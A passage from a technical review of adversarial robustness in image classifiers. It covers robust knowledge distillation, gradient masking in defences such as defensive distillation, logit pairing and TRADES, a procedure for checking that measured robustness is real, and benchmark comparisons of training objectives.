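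Lee and Chung prove that this can happen in a two-layer network trained on artificial data. The student is built so that it cannot detect one of two robust features, and a small share of the training examples contain only that feature. If the teacher is uncertain, robust test error goes to zero. If the teacher is confident, the student still learns the other feature but also memorises noise, and its robust test error is close to one half or higher. The theorem shows that a good teacher can cause overfitting, but it assumes that the student cannot detect some robust features, which the experiments on photographs have to establish.

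A random-label test provides some of that evidence. Lee and Chung shuffled the labels of the unlearnable images and trained a ResNet-18 with the Madry-style loss. The network reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on the shuffled images, so it had memorised them. Robust accuracy on the test set rose and fell almost exactly as it did with the correct labels. When they shuffled the labels of an equal number of learnable images instead, test accuracy dropped sharply. The network evidently learned almost nothing that generalises from the correct labels of the unlearnable images, much as with the hardest images in Lee and colleagues' earlier experiment.

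To connect this to teachers, Lee and Chung measured each teacher's average entropy on unlearnable images under attack. The maximum for ten classes is 2.30. The Chen teacher scored 1.91, Rebuffi 1.58, Bartoldson 0.87 and Gowal 0.20. Across 19 public models, this entropy correlated strongly with the student's robust accuracy, while the teacher's own robust accuracy was no useful guide. They then compared a teacher of very low entropy (0.059) with one of high entropy (1.882), averaging over five distillation methods:

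| Teacher | Student, clean (%) | Student, 20-step PGD (%) | Student, AutoAttack (%) | Fall from peak robust accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low entropy | 84.33 | 42.46 | 40.68 | 7.23 |
| High entropy | 85.10 | 54.97 | 50.59 | 0.53 |

These results are from the final checkpoint. Adding back the drop from the peak suggests that early stopping would narrow the gap under PGD from about 12.5 points to about 6. Robust overfitting therefore accounts for roughly half of the gap, and the confident teacher's students were behind even at their peak.

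Students of the Chen and Gowal teachers differed by only 0.7 points at a perturbation limit of 2/255, where unlearnable images almost disappear, compared with 13.6 points at 8/255. This fits the theory, but weaker attacks also reduce robust overfitting in general. A teacher that is unsure about unlearnable images is probably less confident on other images too, so the correlation with entropy does not prove that the unlearnable images cause the harm.

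### Overconfident labels and adversarial variance

Lee and Chung (2025) attribute the failure to how much a student depends on the particular sample of data it was trained on. They train students on separate halves of the training set, attack each one, and compare the resulting predictions. The adversarial variance is the average KL divergence from the normalised geometric mean of the predictions to each prediction. For example, if two students predict (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6) for the same test image, the mean is (0.62, 0.38) and the variance is 0.092.

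| Teacher | Adversarial variance | Fall from peak, 20-step PGD (points) | Transferable images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | 0.006 | 0.15 | 98.1 |
| Rebuffi | 0.027 | 0.20 | 67.7 |
| Bartoldson | 0.083 | 5.44 | 19.9 |
| Gowal | 0.306 | 7.01 | 14.9 |

Teachers with confident outputs on the student's altered images produced high variance and strong robust overfitting. Lee and Chung tested whether confidence was the cause by mixing increasing shares of the one-hot label into the Rebuffi teacher's outputs, and variance rose steadily with the share. This is better evidence than the comparison between teachers because only the sharpness of the labels changed.

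The last column concerns how attacks on the student affect the teacher. An image is transferable if an attack on the student moves the teacher's prediction at least as close to what the teacher predicts under a direct attack as to what it predicts for the clean image. When an attack on the student doesn't change the teacher's prediction, the teacher still gives a confident label for an image that badly disrupts the student's prediction.

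Sample-wise adaptive adversarial distillation (SAAD) multiplies each image's loss by the entropy of the teacher's prediction on the altered image. A prediction of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) gives a weight of 0.80, and one of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) gives a weight of 0.11. Computing the weights takes no extra passes through the teacher if the method already runs it on altered images. SAAD builds on AdaAD and on IGDM, which extends AdaAD by also matching how the teacher's and student's outputs change under attack.

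| Method, ResNet-18 student | Bartoldson teacher, clean (%) | Bartoldson teacher, AutoAttack (%) | Gowal teacher, clean (%) | Gowal teacher, AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSLAD | 84.28 | 44.42 | 83.83 | 40.57 |
| AdaAD | 85.07 | 44.55 | 85.04 | 43.27 |
| AdaAD with IGDM | 84.75 | 44.94 | 85.67 | 44.76 |
| SAAD | 84.27 | 50.34 | 83.69 | 50.35 |

The weighting accounts for only part of these gains of more than five points, because SAAD also averages the student's weights and the other methods in the table do not. When Lee and Chung added weight averaging to IGDM with the Gowal teacher, it reached 48.18%, which reduces SAAD's lead to 2.2 points. With a more suitable teacher, a larger network from Chen's series, SAAD reached 52.69% and IGDM 52.55%. Changing the teacher therefore helped more than using SAAD, and it reduced SAAD's lead to 0.14 points.

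A variant of SAAD adds a loss that trains the student to match the teacher on clean images, mainly those that SAAD gives little weight. With the Gowal teacher, this raised clean accuracy from 83.69% to 86.39% and lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 50.35% to 49.72%.

### Telling the two explanations apart

Both papers argue that confident labels make the student memorise, and both use the teacher's entropy on altered images as the warning sign. They share their authors and many of their teacher models, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The 2025 paper identifies poor transferability as the main cause of the harm, while the 2026 paper treats it as a symptom and attributes the harm to images whose robust features the student cannot represent.

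With the Gowal teacher, about 85% of the 50,000 training images, or some 42,500, are non-transferable, while only 5,217 are unlearnable for a ResNet-18. At least 37,000 images are therefore non-transferable but learnable. One training run could soften the teacher's labels only on the unlearnable images, and another only on an equal number of learnable, non-transferable images. If the 2026 explanation is right, the first run should remove most of the overfitting and the second very little. If transferability matters instead, both should help.

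Changing the student would be another test. A WRN-34-10 has far fewer unlearnable images than a ResNet-18, so if the 2026 account is right, a confident teacher should harm it much less, even where attacks still transfer poorly.

### Adding a certified bound

Distillation as described so far gives no guarantee of robustness. In June 2026, Melis and colleagues combined it with a loss that helps a verifier prove robustness. Their method, AD-CERT, minimises

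(1 − α) · KL(T(x)||S(x′)) + α · L_IBP

The first term is ARD without the true label. The second, L_IBP, comes from interval bound propagation, which carries a range of possible values through the network one layer at a time. If one input lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.2 and 0.4, their difference lies between 0 and 0.4. The true range may be narrower, for instance if the two inputs always move together, but never wider. L_IBP is the cross-entropy for the lowest margins between the correct class and the others that the ranges at the last layer allow. It is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, whereas an attack gives only a lower bound.

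On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the teacher had 73.55% clean and 41.99% AutoAttack accuracy, but the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the ten images tried, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The AD-CERT student had 53.69% clean and 36.69% AutoAttack accuracy, and the verifier certified 35.84% of the test images. The verifier thus certified nearly all the images that the student classified correctly under AutoAttack, but the student's clean accuracy was about 20 points lower than the teacher's.

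The teacher's contribution is small. At 8/255, MTL-IBP, a method with the same structure but one-hot labels, certified 35.41%. In Melis and colleagues' own runs, AD-CERT averaged 35.78% over three seeds and MTL-IBP averaged 35.05%. At 2/255, AD-CERT certified 65.08% and MTL-IBP 64.41%. SortNet, which uses a specialised architecture, certified more at 8/255 (40.39%) but much less at 2/255 (56.94%).

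At 8/255, Melis and colleagues also found that replacing the robust teacher with a standard one lowered certified accuracy by only about half a point. Querying the robust teacher on altered images, as AdaAD does, lowered certified accuracy by 0.8 points and clean accuracy by almost two. AdaAD's advantage in ordinary distillation therefore does not carry over to certified training.

### Choosing and testing a teacher

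Leaderboard rank is a poor reason to choose a teacher. Lee and Chung's entropy test takes little enough compute to run before training the student. It needs one model with the student's architecture, adversarially trained in the Madry style and stopped at its peak robust accuracy. The training images that this model misclassifies under PGD approximate the unlearnable set, and the test measures the average entropy of each candidate teacher's predictions on the perturbed versions. High entropy is a good sign only if the teacher is also accurate, since a network that always gave every class the same probability would score highest. Lee and Chung considered only teachers more robust than the student could become on its own.

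ARD is sensible to try next because it is the fastest of the three distillation methods. Robust accuracy on held-out images should stay level after the learning rate is lowered. If it drops sharply, the first thing to try is a less confident teacher, or entropy weighting if the teacher can't be changed. AdaAD takes much longer to train, so it is worth using only after robust accuracy has stayed level in an ARD run with the same teacher.

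The comparison should include TRADES on the same student, with the same number of epochs and weight averaging, evaluated at both the best and the final checkpoint. If no suitable robust teacher is available, a standard one can still improve clean accuracy, provided it receives only clean images.

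## Checking that the measured robustness is real

Most attacks follow gradients, so a network can score well either because no input change within the limit fools it, or because such a change exists but the gradient doesn't lead to it. The second case is called gradient masking. It has made several defences based on soft labels or matched outputs seem more robust than they were, and in 2024 it was found in TRADES.

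### How a flat loss hides damaging changes

By the chain rule, the cross-entropy gradient on the pixels of an image with label y is

Σ_i (p_i − y_i) ∇z_i

where ∇z_i is the gradient of logit i with respect to the pixels. PGD loses its way if the differences p_i − y_i round to zero, if the logits hardly vary close to the image, or if the surface is so bumpy that each ∇z_i points towards a small local peak. The damaging changes remain in all three cases.

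Training evaluates a disagreement penalty only at the points its search reaches. A network can lower the penalty by becoming flat across the whole allowed set, or by becoming flat at those points and staying vulnerable elsewhere, and the training loss is the same in both cases. One-hot training with a weak search has this problem too, but a disagreement penalty further encourages the second outcome because it directly rewards small gradients.

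Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Seven relied on making gradients unusable to attackers, and new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. Madry-style training was one of the two exceptions and kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

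### Defensive distillation

In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) trained a network at a high softmax temperature T and recorded its predictions as soft labels. They trained a second network of the same architecture on these labels at the same temperature, then used it at T = 1. They did not train either network on adversarial examples.

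Papernot and colleagues tested an attack that could alter up to 112 pixels. Its success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. The gradients shrank by factors of up to 10³⁰, which they took as a sign that the network had become less sensitive to its input.

Carlini and Wagner (2016) showed in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that the small gradients were largely an artefact of arithmetic. At T = 100 the softmax divides every logit by 100, so the network learns logits roughly 100 times larger. The sum of their absolute values averaged 482, compared with 5.8 in an ordinary network. At T = 1 the softmax uses these larger logits undivided. If the correct logit leads another by 5 in an ordinary network, the other class is e⁻⁵ (0.7%) as probable as the correct one. With a lead of 500 the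 ratio is about 10⁻²¹⁷, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds anything much below 10⁻⁴⁵ to zero. The gradient and its sign are then exactly zero.

Dividing the logits by 100 restores the gradient without changing any predicted class. With this and two other small modifications, the attack made the network assign the target wrong class to 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 36 pixels on average. It succeeded on 86% against a network trained without distillation.

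Carlini and Wagner's follow-up, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), introduced three stronger attacks, one for each of three distance measures. All three succeeded on 100% of the images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. That figure includes successes that required large changes to the image, but under the ℓ∞ measure, the changes needed to fool distilled networks were about as small as those needed to fool ordinary ones. The result agrees with Goldblum and colleagues' later finding that a standard teacher passes on no robustness when the student is trained only on clean images.

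### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed a consistency loss for adversarial training. The total loss is the classification loss plus λ times the squared distance between the logits for the clean and altered images. On ImageNet, with alterations limited to 16/255 and an attacker aiming at a chosen wrong class, they reported 27.9% accuracy, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training on a mixture of clean and altered images.

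Their strongest attack took ten steps of at most 2/255, so it could move a pixel by at most 20/255. Because the allowed range is 32/255 wide, a pixel that started near one end could not reach the other.

In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked a model that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of attack steps from 20 to 100 lowered the model's accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the model predicted the attacker's chosen class for 98.6% of images. The loss around test images was often bumpier than for an ordinary network, and the attack needed more steps, but it still succeeded. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but replied that their published figures came from other, unreleased models. The 0.6% therefore corrects the accuracy of the released model,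 and nobody outside the team could check the published 27.9%.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, ran a broader test that included two methods from the same paper that need less computation. Clean logit pairing matches the logits of two random clean images, which usually belong to different classes. Logit squeezing penalises large logits. Both methods add Gaussian noise to the training images but don't use adversarial examples.

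These are their CIFAR-10 results with a perturbation limit of 16/255, twice the usual limit. SPSA is an attack that estimates the gradient from the model's outputs at randomly shifted inputs. The last column gives the worst result over 100 random restarts of a 400-step attack.

| Training | Clean (%) | SPSA (%) | PGD, 10 steps (%) | PGD, 400 steps, 100 restarts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 73.9 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
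| Logit squeezing | 81.7 | 13.6 | 27.0 | 1.7 |
| Adversarial training, half the batch | 73.8 | 11.4 | 18.6 | 7.3 |
| The same, with adversarial logit pairing | 70.4 | 14.9 | 21.8 | 10.5 |
| Adversarial training, whole batch | 65.7 | 11.8 | 16.0 | 6.7 |
| The same, with adversarial logit pairing | 65.7 | 11.7 | 19.0 | 6.4 |

Logit squeezing looks like the best method in the table under ten-step PGD, but it loses almost all of its robust accuracy under the strong attack. In the same comparison on MNIST, robust accuracy fell from 70.6% to 5.0% for logit squeezing and from 62.4% to 4.1% for clean logit pairing.

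Adversarial logit pairing does better, adding 3.2 points when half of each batch is adversarial but nothing when the whole batch is. With 1,000 test images, the sampling error of each figure is a little under one point, so the half-batch difference is probably real and the whole-batch difference is noise. The gains on Tiny ImageNet were similar, at 4.1 points for the half batch and 0.2 for the whole one. Some of the half-batch benefit may only make up for training on fewer adversarial images.

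The MNIST attack used 10,000 restarts. An attack can need that many because, for some images, only a few starting points succeed, as Mosbach and colleagues showed with histograms of the loss for single images. If one start in a thousand works, ten restarts will include a successful one about 1% of the time, while 10,000 almost always will.

### Soft labels as a replacement for adversarial training

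Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, argued that cheap regularisers could replace adversarial training altogether. They started from a linear approximation of the network. The smallest ℓ∞ change that turns class y into class k is then

(z_y − z_k) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_k‖₁

the lead of the correct logit divided by how fast the attacker can shrink it. In their measurements, adversarial training reduced both quantities, the denominator much more than the numerator. They proposed to get the same effect with label smoothing or logit squeezing, plus Gaussian noise on the training images. On CIFAR-10 they reported about 50% accuracy under iterative white-box attacks, compared with about 47% for adversarial training.

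The formula can overstate robustness because the gradients in its denominator describe only the immediate surroundings of the clean image. A network that is flat there and steep a little further out gets a good score. Small logits do not in themselves make a network more robust. Halving every logit halves both the numerator and the denominator, and the prediction for every image, clean or attacked, stays the same.

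Mosbach and colleagues' figures for logit squeezing support the same conclusion, but they are not a direct correction to the 50% figure because they come from separately trained networks and a perturbation limit twice as large.

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced gradient masking with label smoothing in *Guidance Through Surrogate*. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with one-step attacks that started from large random noise. Under 20-step PGD, the network's accuracy was 0% without smoothing and about 75% when the labels gave the correct class a probability of only 0.25. The effect was much smaller when training used ten attack steps. Most of the soft-label methods described earlier use ten steps, which lowers the risk of masking, but the one- and two-step methods need closer checking.

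### Why TRADES looked safer than logit pairing

TRADES uses the same KL divergence for its search and its penalty, so if the search works, a small penalty means that predictions vary little across the allowed set. Logit pairing penalises a distance between logits but searches with cross-entropy, and on ImageNet that search targets one chosen class. Even if the search were perfect, the logits might differ more elsewhere in the set.

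The evidence mostly supported this confidence, since TRADES networks trained at β = 6 had held up well under both long PGD runs and AutoAttack. TRADES is still widely used, and *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) found that it did better overall than Madry-style training when fine-tuning pretrained networks. But all of this depends on the search working, and a KL search can end at an image that is easier to classify.

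### Unstable runs of TRADES

Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that the search sometimes does fail. They trained networks on CIFAR-100 at β = 3, changing only the random seed:

| Run | PGD, 10 steps (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First seed | 24.41 | 20.27 | 4.14 |
| Second seed | 28.72 | 10.42 | 18.30 |

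Anyone who compared the two runs by PGD would have kept the second, which is half as robust. Li and colleagues call such runs unstable and counted them in ten runs per setting, at a learning rate of 0.1:

| β | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 | Batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Higher learning rates and datasets with more classes also made instability more likely. Small batches and high learning rates both make the weight updates noisier, which may be why both increase instability. A setting with no failures in ten runs may still be unstable, because a setting that fails in a quarter of all runs would produce ten good runs in a row about 6% of the time.

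Li and colleagues attribute the gap to gradient masking. In an unstable run, the search used in training no longer finds the most damaging changes. The KL term then stays small whether or not the network is robust, so training does little to correct the fault. A low β makes this worse by weakening the term further. The best evidence that the problem lies in the search is that the instability disappeared when Li and colleagues replaced the KL search with ordinary ten-step PGD. The failure therefore seems to begin in the matched search, which was supposed to set TRADES apart from logit pairing. Replacing the search need not reduce robustness, since Gowal and colleagues found that a cross-entropy search did about as well as a KL search under the TRADES outer loss.

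The proposed warning measure is the first-order stationarity condition (FOSC), which estimates how much more the search could have gained. Let g be the gradient of the search loss at the altered image and δ the change so far. Then

FOSC = ε Σ_j |g_j| − Σ_j δ_j g_j

A pixel contributes nothing if its gradient is zero or if it has already moved all the way to the limit ε in the gradient's direction. With ε = 8 and a gradient of 0.5, a pixel at +8 contributes 0, a pixel at +2 contributes 3, and a pixel at −8 contributes 8. A high total means that the search stopped at a point that is not a local maximum of the loss. The measure takes only one more gradient computation, so it is practical to monitor during training.

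FOSC does not detect every kind of gradient masking. In a defensively distilled network, the gradients round to zero, so FOSC would also be zero and would wrongly indicate that the failed search had converged perfectly.

Some unstable runs recovered on their own, and the gap between PGD and AutoAttack returned to normal. This gave Li and colleagues the idea of pushing a run out of the bad state by adding Gaussian noise to the training images whenever FOSC exceeds a threshold. They also recommend choosing safer settings or retraining. Noise was also used to train the logit-squeezing networks whose robustness PGD overestimated, so a run repaired this way still needs to be tested with a full attack.

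Nobody seems to have published an independent replication. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature synthesis, repeats the diagnosis and remedies without new training runs. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* had earlier described the gradients of TRADES as relatively stable, but that finding concerned weight updates on randomly labelled data, so the two findings are compatible.

The study bears on older results. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of β for values from 0.1 to 5 using only PGD, so their results for low β most need checking with a second attack. The problem is less likely on CIFAR-10 because it has fewer classes, but it is still possible.

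### A checking procedure

The checks below run from cheap to expensive, so that a bad run fails early.

1. Before training, set aside part of the training set for choosing checkpoints, and fix the threat model and the number of seeds.
2. In every epoch, run ten-step PGD with cross-entropy on the held-out images. On the training images, log FOSC and the accuracy on clean and on altered copies.
3. After training, give PGD more steps, several step sizes and many restarts, until accuracy stops falling.
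4. Widen the perturbation limit in stages until the attacker can replace the image completely. Accuracy should fall at every stage and end at zero.
5. Run an attack that needs no gradients, such as Square Attack or SPSA, and try adversarial examples made on a separately trained robust network.
6. Run all of AutoAttack on the full test set, for every seed.
7. Write an attack for the method itself. If training changed the scale of the logits, rescale them. If the loss compares features, attack the features.

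Athalye and colleagues list five patterns that point to gradient masking: one-step attacks beat iterative ones, black-box attacks beat white-box ones, attacks with no limit on perturbation size succeed less than 100% of the time, random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, and raising the perturbation limit does not increase the attack's success. A sixth pattern, specific to consistency training, is that the network classifies the altered training images better than the clean ones, which means the search for adversarial examples is making images easier to classify.

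A failure at step 4 is strong evidence that the measured robustness is not real. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which attacks classifiers for marks on voting ballots, ran a momentum version of PGD with a perturbation limit of 255/255. One ResNet-20 still had 16% accuracy, although that limit lets an attacker turn any image into any other.

The results of step 5 need more careful interpretation. Bad gradients don't affect Square Attack, but it can need a great many queries (*RobustBlack*, 2024), so a failed run is weak evidence of robustness. SPSA beat ten-step PGD on every CIFAR-10 network in Mosbach and colleagues' table, including the adversarially trained ones, because ten steps were too few at that limit. A fair comparison uses the strengthened PGD from step 3. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) makes the same comparison on a range of simpler classifiers. SPSA was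 weaker than PGD on nearly all of them, and the paper attributes the exception to gradient masking.

Some gap between PGD and AutoAttack is normal, since AutoAttack also targets individual wrong classes. Tack and colleagues' final Madry-style and TRADES baselines scored about 4.5 points lower under AutoAttack than under 100-step PGD, and adding their full method widened the gap to between 7 and 8 points. PGD alone therefore overstates the method's gain, though none of these networks is as badly off as the unstable TRADES run. A gap above about five points is a good reason to check which of AutoAttack's component attacks caused it. If the two PGD variants account for nearly all of it, plain PGD was probably too weak. If Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, adds several points, the problem is that the network's gradients are misleading PGD.

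Passing every test does not prove that a defence is robust, because only a certificate rules out attacks that nobody has tried. Naseer and colleagues found that defences with heavy label smoothing generally passed the tests in Athalye and colleagues' list but then lost much of their accuracy to an attack guided by a second, unmasked network.

Checkpoint selection can mislead even a careful team. The usual protocol keeps the epoch with the highest PGD accuracy and runs AutoAttack once at the end. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) uses this protocol with ten-step PGD on validation images. It seems harmless there, because the full AutoAttack found nothing that its two PGD variants had missed. In an unstable TRADES run, however, gradient masking raises PGD accuracy, so the protocol selects the masked epochs. The final AutoAttack run then reveals the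 low robustness, but the better checkpoints may be gone by then.

It is safer to save a checkpoint every few epochs, discard those with a warning sign, and run AutoAttack's two PGD variants and Square Attack on the held-out images for the few that remain. Only the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under all three attacks combined should be evaluated on the test set. With 1,000 held-out images and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 1.6 points, so smaller differences should not determine which checkpoint is chosen.

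At β = 6 and a batch size of 128, one in ten TRADES runs was unstable. At that failure rate, there is a 73% chance that a three-seed comparison will include no failed runs of the method. Published results should include failed runs alongside the average of the successful ones.

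## Comparing accuracy and robustness across objectives

A new objective improves the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy only if it raises one without lowering the other. In controlled comparisons, TRADES mostly exchanges one for the other, and increasing β raises robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. Later soft-target and consistency methods improve the trade-off, usually by one or two percentage points, whereas extra training images have raised both accuracies by six to ten points.

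### What a fair comparison keeps constant

Most published comparisons change more than the objective. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) point out that the top models on public leaderboards also differ in architecture, training settings and synthetic data. The benchmark fixes all three to compare fast adversarial training methods. On CIFAR-10, it trains a ResNet-18 with each method for 100 epochs, using the same optimiser and augmentation. It keeps the checkpoint with the highest ten-step PGD accuracy on 1,000 held-out images and repeats each run with three seeds.

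Two of their baselines use the same Madry-style loss. One reached 85.35% clean accuracy and 44.33% under AutoAttack. The other, which averaged the network's weights during training, reached 82.36% and 50.49%. A paper that averaged weights for its new method but not for its baseline could therefore report a six-point gain in robustness that came from the averaging rather than the loss. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* gave a similar warning in 2021, showing that TRADES set a new record under AutoAttack when retrained with the same loss and better settings.

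The comparison also depends on the search budget. NuAT, a consistency method with a one-step search, reached 80.98% clean and 50.10% robust accuracy in Pan and Yao's benchmark. Both figures are slightly below the weight-averaged baseline's, but training took 42% as long. The consistency term there saved computation without improving the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

Pan and Yao apply label smoothing of 0.4 to every method and argue that this favours none of them. That is doubtful when comparing targets, because smoothing may help a method with one-hot targets more than one whose targets are already soft.

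Even with everything else fixed, comparing one model from each objective cannot show whether the trade-off has improved. Suppose a new method reaches 84.0% clean and 49.0% robust accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' sweep, TRADES reached 83.82% and 49.67% at β = 3, and interpolating between β = 3 and β = 2 gives about 49.5% robust accuracy at 84.0% clean. The new method is therefore about half a point less robust than TRADES at the same clean accuracy. Comparing it only with TRADES at β = 5 would miss this, because the new method gains 2.3 points of clean accuracy and loses only 1.6 points of robust accuracy. A fair test therefore plots clean against robust accuracy as a curve for each objective. Madry-style training has no β, but varying the perturbation limit or the share of clean images also produces a curve.

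The ranking of methods can also depend on how clean and AutoAttack accuracy are averaged. Wang, Ye and colleagues rank methods by the ordinary mean of the two and also by the harmonic mean, which penalises a low value more. In their CIFAR-10 comparison, learned smoothening has 84.06% clean and 49.82% AutoAttack accuracy, while ReBAT, a recipe with weight averaging, has 82.09% and 50.72%. Learned smoothening has the higher ordinary mean (66.9 against 66.4), but ReBAT has the higher harmonic mean (62.7 against 62.6).

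### Results under common protocols

The table combines the July 2026 benchmark by Sournac and colleagues with the April 2026 experiments by Wang, Ye and colleagues. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, as percentages averaged over three runs. Only figures in the same row are comparable. "Two-copy consistency" is Tack and colleagues' method, and the last column is the study's own method.

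| Study | Network and dataset | Madry-style | TRADES | Two-copy consistency | Own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sournac and colleagues | WRN-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 85.11 / 51.63 | 84.53 / 52.92 | – | – |
| Sournac and colleagues | The same, with weight perturbation | 85.28 / 53.57 | 84.89 / 55.85 | – | 88.16 / 55.38 |
| Wang, Ye and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 82.92 / 46.74 | 79.67 / 47.62 | 83.42 / 47.72 | 83.69 / 47.94 |
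| Wang, Ye and colleagues | WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 87.49 / 50.96 | 85.35 / 51.88 | 86.90 / 50.83 | 87.54 / 51.76 |
| Wang, Ye and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 56.56 / 25.02 | 55.39 / 24.51 | 58.53 / 25.39 | 58.53 / 25.65 |
| Wang, Ye and colleagues | WRN-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 59.95 / 27.27 | 59.51 / 27.71 | 60.84 / 27.74 | 59.89 / 27.81 |
| Wang, Ye and colleagues | ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 46.32 / 17.07 | 46.75 / 16.60 | 46.54 / 17.60 | 46.77 / 17.88 |
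| Wang, Ye and colleagues | WRN-28-10, Tiny-ImageNet | 47.79 / 20.00 | 51.14 / 20.02 | 50.12 / 20.64 | 49.32 / 21.30 |

In six of the eight rows, TRADES is better than Madry-style training on one measure and worse on the other. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it loses 3.3 points of clean accuracy and gains only 0.9 points of robust accuracy. For the same network on CIFAR-100, it is worse on both measures. TRADES is clearly better only on Tiny-ImageNet with the larger network, where the gain is entirely in clean accuracy.

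TRADES does better with weight perturbation, gaining 2.3 points of robustness and losing 0.4 points of clean accuracy. When Sournac and colleagues also masked out random patches of the training images, TRADES beat the corresponding Madry-style version by 2.8 points on clean accuracy and 3.7 on robust accuracy. With AugMix and no weight perturbation, however, TRADES averaged only 47.71% under AutoAttack (standard deviation 7.76 points across three seeds), while Madry-style training averaged 52.17% (standard deviation 0.18). At least one TRADES run must have gone badly wrong, like the unstable runs Li and colleagues found, although Sournac and colleagues do not diagnose the cause.

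Two-copy consistency improves clean accuracy by 0.2 to 2.3 points and robust accuracy by 0.4 to 1.0 points in five of its six rows. The robustness gains are close in size to the variation between runs, but robustness improves in nearly every row. The method also uses twice the search budget per epoch. Wang, Ye and colleagues' own method is more robust than Madry-style training in all six rows, by 0.5 to 1.3 points, with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

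The largest improvement comes from Sournac and colleagues' evidential method, which has 3.3 points more clean accuracy than TRADES with weight perturbation but is 0.5 points less robust. With patch masking, it has both higher clean accuracy (87.37% against 85.40%) and slightly higher robust accuracy (56.49% against 56.39%). In their ablation with AugMix, the full method averages 71.51% over clean and AutoAttack accuracy. Replacing its special loss on clean images with cross-entropy lowers this to 69.56%, and removing weight perturbation lowers it to 68.46%. Changing only the search loss makes little difference, giving 71.26% with cross-entropy and 71.52% with KL. The consistency term is essential, but much of the advantage over TRADES seems to come from the clean loss.

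Results for MART illustrate why objectives must be compared under the same strong attack. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, Wang, Ye and colleagues found that MART was 2.5 points more accurate than Madry-style training under 100-step PGD. Under AutoAttack, the two were level (46.70% and 46.74%). MART's clean accuracy was five points lower.

Weight averaging with ordinary labels is another strong baseline. In figures that Wang, Ye and colleagues collected for a PreAct-ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it reaches 83.50% clean and 49.89% robust accuracy. Temporal ensembling reaches 82.04% and 50.12%, and learned smoothening 84.06% and 49.82%. The numbers come from several papers, so differences of half a point mean little, and neither soft-target method is clearly ahead of weight averaging.

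In their CIFAR-100 comparison for ResNet-18, the methods look even more like points on one trade-off curve between clean and robust accuracy. HAT has 59.19% clean and 23.75% robust accuracy, temporal ensembling has 56.45% and 26.30%, and Wu and colleagues' rectified labels have 56.54% and 26.42%. The average of clean and robust accuracy is between 41.38% and 41.48% for all three.

Neither clean nor robust accuracy measures how well a network's uncertainty identifies its mistakes. Sournac and colleagues let each network reject images when its uncertainty was high. Improved KL had a higher average accuracy than Madry-style training (69.90% against 68.05%) but a slightly worse error score across rejection thresholds (8.00 against 7.85, where lower is better). Under AutoAttack, with errors limited to 5%, networks trained with AugMix could classify only 23% of images with improved KL and 26% with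 TRADES plus weight perturbation. For a system that hands uncertain cases to a person, how well uncertainty identifies mistakes could matter more than a percentage point of robust accuracy.

### Fine-tuning pretrained networks

The evidence for TRADES is stronger when training starts from a pretrained network. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (August 2025) compares it with Madry-style training on 40 pretrained networks and six small datasets. Both losses use the same ten-step cross-entropy search for adversarial examples, with perturbations limited to 4/255, and each configuration is tuned separately.

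The study ranked small, medium and large networks separately, and TRADES accounted for eight of the nine top-three places. Its advantage grew with network size and appeared mainly in convolutional and hybrid networks. For networks built only on attention, the two losses ranked about equally.

One small network, EdgeNeXt, is on the list with both losses. Its accuracy, averaged over six datasets and five test conditions, is 48.9% with TRADES and 42.9% with Madry-style training (sums of 14.66 and 12.88). That is a large difference for a change of loss, but four of the five conditions involve altered images, so a loss that lowered clean accuracy to gain robustness could also raise this average. The ranking shows that TRADES is a good default for fine-tuning, but it doesn't settle whether TRADES improves the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness.

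The guide also recommends using different losses for robust pretraining and fine-tuning, because the best configuration did so on five of the six datasets. But all five robustly pretrained networks in the study came from Madry-style training, so switching losses meant fine-tuning with TRADES. The result may only repeat the finding that TRADES is better for fine-tuning.

### What separates the leaders on RobustBench

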